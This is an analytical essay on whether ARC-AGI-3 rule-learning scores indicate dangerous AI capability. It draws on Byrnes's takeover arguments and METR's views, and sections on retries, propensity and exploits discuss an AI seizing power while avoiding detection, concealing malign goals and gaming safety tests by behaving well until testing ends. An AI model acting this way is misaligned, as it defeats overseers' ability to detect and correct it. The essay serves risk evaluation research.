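ARC-AGI-3 evidently separates models that ARC-AGI-2 can't, though some of the difference is in how well they take notes. That doesn't establish whether it also separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software work, give a hint. Between Sol and Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose eightfold, while the Terminal-Bench score rose from 37.3% to 57.9%, according to ASCII. The two increases can't be compared directly because the squared penalty in ARC-AGI-3 exaggerates the first, but a large gain on the games clearly need not mean an equally large gain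 in practical skill.

A direct test would compare many models on a risk measure R, a general capability index G and a rule-induction score A:

R = a + bG + cA + error

If c were clearly different from zero, the rule-induction score would help predict risk even among models with the same general capability. A researcher would use models released within the same few months to limit the influence of release date, and give them the same memory and tools in every test to limit the influence of the harness. Only three models in the comparison above have both an ARC-AGI-3 score and a pass rate from AISI. Because the equation has three unknown coefficients, it would normally fit three models perfectly even if rule induction had nothing to do with risk.

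## Is fast learning of unfamiliar rules the capability that matters for risk?

With so few models to compare, the case for rule induction as the capability that matters for risk rests, for now, on an argument with four premises:

1. *Novelty.* The gravest harms require a system to act in situations unlike its training data.
2. *Learning.* To act well in such a situation, a system has to learn quickly how the situation works.
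3. *Transfer.* Puzzles and games measure this ability in a form that carries over to other situations.
4. *Bottleneck.* No other capability that we can measure limits grave harm more tightly.

If all four were true, a system that scored badly on these tests could not cause the most serious kinds of harm, even if it did very well on tests of chemistry or hacking.

Chollet and colleagues call adaptation the core of intelligence, and the ARC Prize Foundation (2025) calls ARC-AGI-3 a proxy for general, human-like intelligence. Both claims are about intelligence, though, and neither implies that a model with a low score is safe.

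In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) thinks a superintelligent system will be able to work out for itself whatever it doesn't know, rather than already knowing everything. He imagines a million fast copies of a brilliant mathematician who have never heard of cryptocurrency. After a day of reading and experimenting, which to them is months or years, they understand it better than any human expert. He expects a system like this to be able to take over the world if it chooses to. He bases this view on how human brains learn, not on puzzle scores.

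Others judge risk by different factors. METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) lists three for the US government to plan around: AI systems are carrying out longer tasks on their own, they are getting better at AI research, and they will plausibly end up with unintended or malign goals. The AI companies' safety frameworks also cover expert knowledge in fields such as biology.

### Harms with and without a precedent

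An AI that tried to take power from people would have no successful example in its training data to imitate. The situation would also keep changing as its opponents reacted. Byrnes argues that language models get nearly all their capability from imitating human text, which brings them quickly to the level of existing human knowledge but not clearly beyond it. If he is right, imitation won't be enough for an AI to succeed in a conflict that nobody has been through before.

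Other grave harms have precedents. Chemists first made nerve agents in the 1930s, and many cyberattacks exploit well-known kinds of software flaws. A model that helps a malicious group repeat such harms mainly needs knowledge, because the group's members can deal with whatever is new.

The novelty premise is much more convincing for an AI acting alone against people than for an AI that helps people do a known kind of harm. Some details of a known method do change with each repeat, since a different supplier's chemicals contain different impurities and borrowed equipment behaves in unexpected ways. But an experienced chemist has seen most of these problems before, even if not in the same combination.

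### Fast learning or preparation

Byrnes points out that people who try a new kind of remote-controlled robot get much better at operating it within a few hours, and nobody has to run a research project first. He expects a single AI design to be able to learn industrial design, or any other job, in the same way.

He contrasts this with two more common views. Economists tend to expect people to do the research and development needed to fit AI to each new use. Researchers who think language models will become generally intelligent expect other AIs to do that work. On both views, preparation can replace fast learning. Developers collect data about a new kind of situation, build simulations of it and train the system until the situation is no longer unfamiliar. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, AI reaches new areas this way today, and companies pay for the data and for programs that check the results.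 A hostile government could prepare a system for a particular attack in the same way.

Preparation takes time and money, however, and may leave traces. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues expected existing AI technology to take another five to ten years to spread, even within businesses. People have some chance to notice a danger while a system is being prepared for a new task, but they lose that chance if the system can learn the task on the spot. Fast learning may therefore affect how suddenly a danger appears more than how great it is.

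Byrnes expects the kind of AI he describes to appear very suddenly. He guesses that people could train it from scratch on about one gaming graphics processor, and that it would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most. He says the hardware guess rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. The timing guess follows mainly from his belief that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet. Both guesses are much less certain than the general point about preparation.

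If AIs do the preparation themselves, it could also become fast and cheap. In that case, automated AI research would be the ability to watch for, as METR already emphasises. Byrnes thinks waiting for that sign would be too late. He expects AIs to become excellent at AI research through a competence that extends to every other field, so they would already be dangerous.

### From games to other situations

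ARC Prize's best evidence that puzzle ability transfers to practical work is its account of recent progress. *ARC-AGI-3* claims that in 2024 ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to show precisely when AI systems began to reason, with OpenAI's o1 and o3, and that reasoning later made coding agents useful to companies. By this account, puzzle scores rose before practical ability did.

This is partly true, since language models grew enormously for years without doing well on the puzzles, and their scores jumped once they began to reason at length. But ARC-AGI-1 probably wasn't the only benchmark to show the change, because o1's results on a mathematics competition also improved as it reasoned for longer. The ARC Prize Foundation later wrote that it had "detected a discontinuous advancement" in o3. The foundation could test the model before its release only because OpenAI gave it access, so outsiders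 got no warning from the puzzles before OpenAI was ready to announce the model.

Even if ARC Prize is right about 2024, one success can't show whether puzzle scores predict practical ability or just rise along with it. Results from DiG-bench suggest that transfer is limited even between two sets of games, since software that nearly solved the public ARC-AGI-3 games did not help on the hardest DiG-bench ones. The games are also unusually convenient to learn, because they are small and nothing changes while the player thinks. Their designers have also checked that people can solve them, while problems in a real laboratory or company network come with no such guarantee.

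A test can expose a weakness without resembling the real world. A general-purpose model that fails at simple games, even with a good memory and plenty of time, would probably also struggle in more complicated unfamiliar situations. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, although it is weak evidence of what the model can do in familiar situations.

The games are even less suitable as an alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented ARC-AGI-3 as one, and reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. That improvement came within six months, when ARC Prize measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, but ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. The two positions are consistent, because a high score can be progress towards AGI without meaning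 that AGI has arrived.

Chollet had proposed a different criterion in December 2024: AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Designers might need many months of failed attempts before they could be confident that no such tasks were left, so any warning of danger based on this criterion would probably come too late.

### Knowledge, reliability and the weakest link

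An AI would need several abilities at once to cause grave harm on its own, and the weakest would limit what it could do. Language models already know more facts than any person, so their weakness may be learning rather than knowledge. Chollet and colleagues seemed to agree in January 2026, when they wrote that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce paradigm-shifting innovation were still science fiction.

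Their account of current AI suggests the opposite, however. They argue that how well a model reasons about a subject depends on how much it knows about that subject, and that this is less true of people. They therefore conclude that reliable automation requires both knowledge of the subject and results that a program can check.

Many cyberattacks meet both conditions. Much has been published on computer security, and an attempt to break into a system usually either works or visibly fails. Much laboratory work meets only the knowledge condition, because experiments take days and someone has to interpret the results. If Chollet and colleagues are right, testers should look for danger in current models subject by subject, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does with its cyber tests.

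Reliability can also limit a system more tightly than learning does. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, the probability that it completes n steps without a mistake is

pⁿ

A plan with 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time if each step has a 99% chance of success, and 90% of the time if each step has a 99.9% chance. A system can make this improvement without learning any new rules. If it stayed at 99% but noticed and repaired half of its errors, it would complete the plan about 61% of the time.

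Some of this reliability may come from learning, though. An agent often fails at a long task because something behaves unexpectedly, and it has to work out why before it can recover. Time horizons and game scores therefore probably measure overlapping abilities.

Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness is a further problem for the argument. Either the games measure the ability that limits grave harm, and that limit has almost disappeared for the best models, or they don't, and the transfer premise is false.

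The way to resolve this is to say that learning comes in degrees, and that the games test only what an untrained person can learn in half an hour. Learning to run a company or developing a new science takes much longer. These more demanding kinds of learning could still be what current systems lack most, but ARC-AGI-3 could no longer measure how good a leading model is at them.

This is roughly how Byrnes could defend his own view. His example of something current AI can't do is found a company and build it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He predicts that language models will never manage it, whatever developers add in training or software. He does not argue for this prediction in the essay, and says he could be wrong. Astra's success in short games makes it harder to maintain that language models can't learn unfamiliar rules at all, but it does not refute him.

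### An expert that can't learn and a learner that knows little

Two imaginary systems help separate knowledge from the ability to learn. The *expert* knows chemistry and computer networks as well as any specialist, but can't learn even a simple new game. The *learner* picks up any game as quickly as a person, but starts out knowing little beyond how to read.

| | Expert | Learner, on its first day |
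|---|---|---|
| Guide a malicious group through a known synthesis | probably | no |
| Break into a network of standard, undefended machines | probably | no |
| Cope with a security system unlike any described before | no | only if it needs no background knowledge |
| Score on chemistry and cyber tests | high | low |
| Score on ARC-AGI-3 | near zero | about human level |

The expert is a counterexample to the bottleneck premise. It could contribute to many deaths despite scoring near zero on the games, because the people it helps can adapt to unfamiliar situations themselves. GPT-5.5 is a partial real-life example: it completed a simulated network attack but scored below 1% on the games. The expert would be much less dangerous on its own, because anyone who found something it did not recognise could stop it.

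The learner is harmless at first, and how long it stays harmless depends on how fast it runs. A person may need ten years to go from school chemistry to independent research. If the learner can do a year of human study in one day of computing, it could finish the same reading in ten days.

Reading is only part of the training, however. Thinking faster doesn't make experiments finish sooner, and manuals leave out much of what a skilled chemist does by hand. The learner would also have to remember what it learned over the whole period. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can carry lessons from one level to the next, but the games are separate, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a system can accumulate knowledge for weeks.

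Byrnes objects to capability tests in general because an AI that keeps learning may not understand something when tested, then figure it out later. A chemistry test on a student's first day would give a misleading picture of the student for the same reason.

This suggests a more limited use for rule-induction scores that does not depend on all four premises. If a model learns quickly, a reassuring result on a dangerous-capability test goes out of date sooner, so testers should repeat the test more often, or first give the model the relevant literature and several days to study it. For a system like the expert, which can't learn, one thorough test would stay valid for much longer.

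### Cheap retries and costly mistakes

A slow learner can make up for its weakness with more attempts, as long as failure costs little. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability c of ending the whole effort, for example because somebody notices and closes the gap. If the system can otherwise try as often as it likes, its chance of eventually succeeding is

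p / (p + (1 − p)c)

The formula compares the two ways the effort can end. On each attempt, the system succeeds with probability p and fails permanently with probability (1 − p)c. Otherwise, it tries again.

The table compares a clumsy system that succeeds on 1% of attempts with a quick learner that succeeds on 50%.

| Chance that a failure ends the effort | Clumsy system | Quick learner |
|---|---|---|
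| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 9% | 91% |
| 100% | 1% | 50% |

If failure has no consequences, both systems eventually succeed, though the clumsy one needs 100 attempts on average and the quick learner needs two. If each failure carries even a 10% risk of discovery, the clumsy system has only a small chance of success, while the quick learner's chances barely change.

Whether an attacker can keep retrying with little risk often depends on having a copy of the target to practise on. Someone who wants to break into a widely used program can install it on their own computer and fail there thousands of times without the owner of the real target knowing. An attacker can also practise on anything a computer can simulate accurately. But there may be no accurate copy to practise on when deceiving an official, handling a dangerous pathogen or moving through a closely watched network,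 and a single mistake can end the attempt. An AI that tried to seize power would probably face many such situations, so learning in few actions should matter most for the scenarios that worry Byrnes.

Running many copies of a system increases the number of attempts, but the formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies of the same model tend to share its mistakes, so a thousand of them may all fail for the same reason. But they can also share what they learn. Byrnes lists cloning, and combining what the clones have learned, among the ways AI could surpass people. If one copy's discovery reaches all the others, the group can learn quickly even when each copy learns slowly.

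ARC-AGI-3 does not fully measure the efficiency that matters when mistakes are serious. Its designers argue that taking fewer actions reduces exposure to danger, but this is true only if all actions are about equally risky. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. A careful agent that takes 20 actions without losing a life scores 100% for the level, while a reckless one that takes 15, including a fatal mistake and a restart, scores 115%. In a closely watched network, that mistake would have ended the reckless agent's only attempt. A test for such situations would have to count irreversible mistakes separately or allow only one attempt.

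### What a system can do and what it will try to do

A dangerous ability causes harm only if someone or something uses it. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) defines existential risk from AI as the threat from a system with both the capability and the objective to eradicate humanity, directly or indirectly. A system's *propensity* is what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.

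*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* focuses on agency as the source of danger. It considers whether AI agents might come to deceive others to advance their own interests, as people sometimes do. Byrnes points out that even what counts as an opportunity depends on motivation. For example, an AI that cares about human welfare would have no use for a chance to extort people with a biological weapon.

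Scores on the puzzles and games do not show what a system will try to do. In ARC-AGI-3, every model's prompt states that its goal is to win, so the score measures how well the model pursues a goal it was given. The model has to work out what counts as winning, but the game's designer chose that goal. A model that would never hurt anyone could therefore get the same score as one that would readily do so. When Chollet and colleagues previewed the benchmark in January 2026, they listed alignment among the capabilities it would require, but alignment is not one of the four abilities in the published version.

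The scoring rules don't distinguish a fair win from an exploit either. ARC Prize explains its limit on each level's score with the example of an AI that finds a two-action exploit on a level that takes people 20 actions. The limit stops this level from dominating the result, but the AI still gets the maximum of 115% for it. To study propensity, a researcher could build a shortcut into a game, forbid the model to use it, and record whether the model uses it anyway.

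Rule learning could also make propensity harder to measure. METR thinks AI systems will plausibly conceal their malign goals and resist attempts to remove them. A system that quickly works out what an unfamiliar environment rewards might also work out what a safety test rewards, and behave well until the test is over. A high game score is no evidence that a model does this, but testers should be more cautious about trusting a model's good behaviour if it could be gaming the test in this way.

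When people misuse a model, they supply the objective themselves, so the imaginary expert might be dangerous even if it had no goals. The risk then depends on whether it refuses harmful requests and how easily users can get around the refusal, and ARC-AGI tests neither.

### ARC Prize's advice to the US government

ARC Prize doesn't recommend using only its own benchmarks to judge AI. In *ARC Prize Foundation Response*, sent to the White House in March 2025 about its planned AI strategy, Wagner (2025) asked the government to lead the development of global AI standards, set up a federal benchmarking hub and support independent benchmarking organisations.

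Wagner called ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark that measures how efficiently AI models acquire new skills, which she described as the essence of intelligence. But she also recommended a varied collection of tests, covering both practical capabilities and the ability to generalise. She proposed working groups on subjects including cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. When she listed the purposes of different benchmarks, she gave ARC-AGI as the example for generalisation and AILuminate as the example for safety. ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter*, a shorter public version, adds that the hub should report regularly on AI's capabilities, risks and limitations. This advice fits poorly with the bottleneck premise, because someone who believed that rule learning was the tightest limit on harm would have less need for the other tests.

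The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, matches the ARC Prize Foundation's three recommendations less closely than the foundation suggested when it announced that all of them were included. By the foundation's own account, the plan gives the work on evaluation to four government bodies instead of one central hub. As evidence that the plan includes its recommendation on standards, the foundation quotes a passage about countering authoritarian influence in international organisations, which does not mention benchmarks.

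The White House's AI Action Plan calls for federal agencies to work with researchers on AI evaluation, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. ARC Prize had wanted this, but it is unclear how much influence it had, because METR had also asked the government to lead the creation of formal standards for how and when developers should measure their systems.

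Wagner's main arguments were about innovation and competition with China, and she praised benchmarks for focusing researchers on unsolved problems. Chollet and colleagues likewise write that ARC Prize exists to inspire and reward open progress towards AGI. Byrnes would presumably find this worrying, because he considers the search for a more powerful kind of AI than language models to be the most dangerous research. He also complains that the people doing it describe their work with reassuring words such as "adaptability". If he is right, a public contest for efficient learning may help create the dangerous ability it measures.
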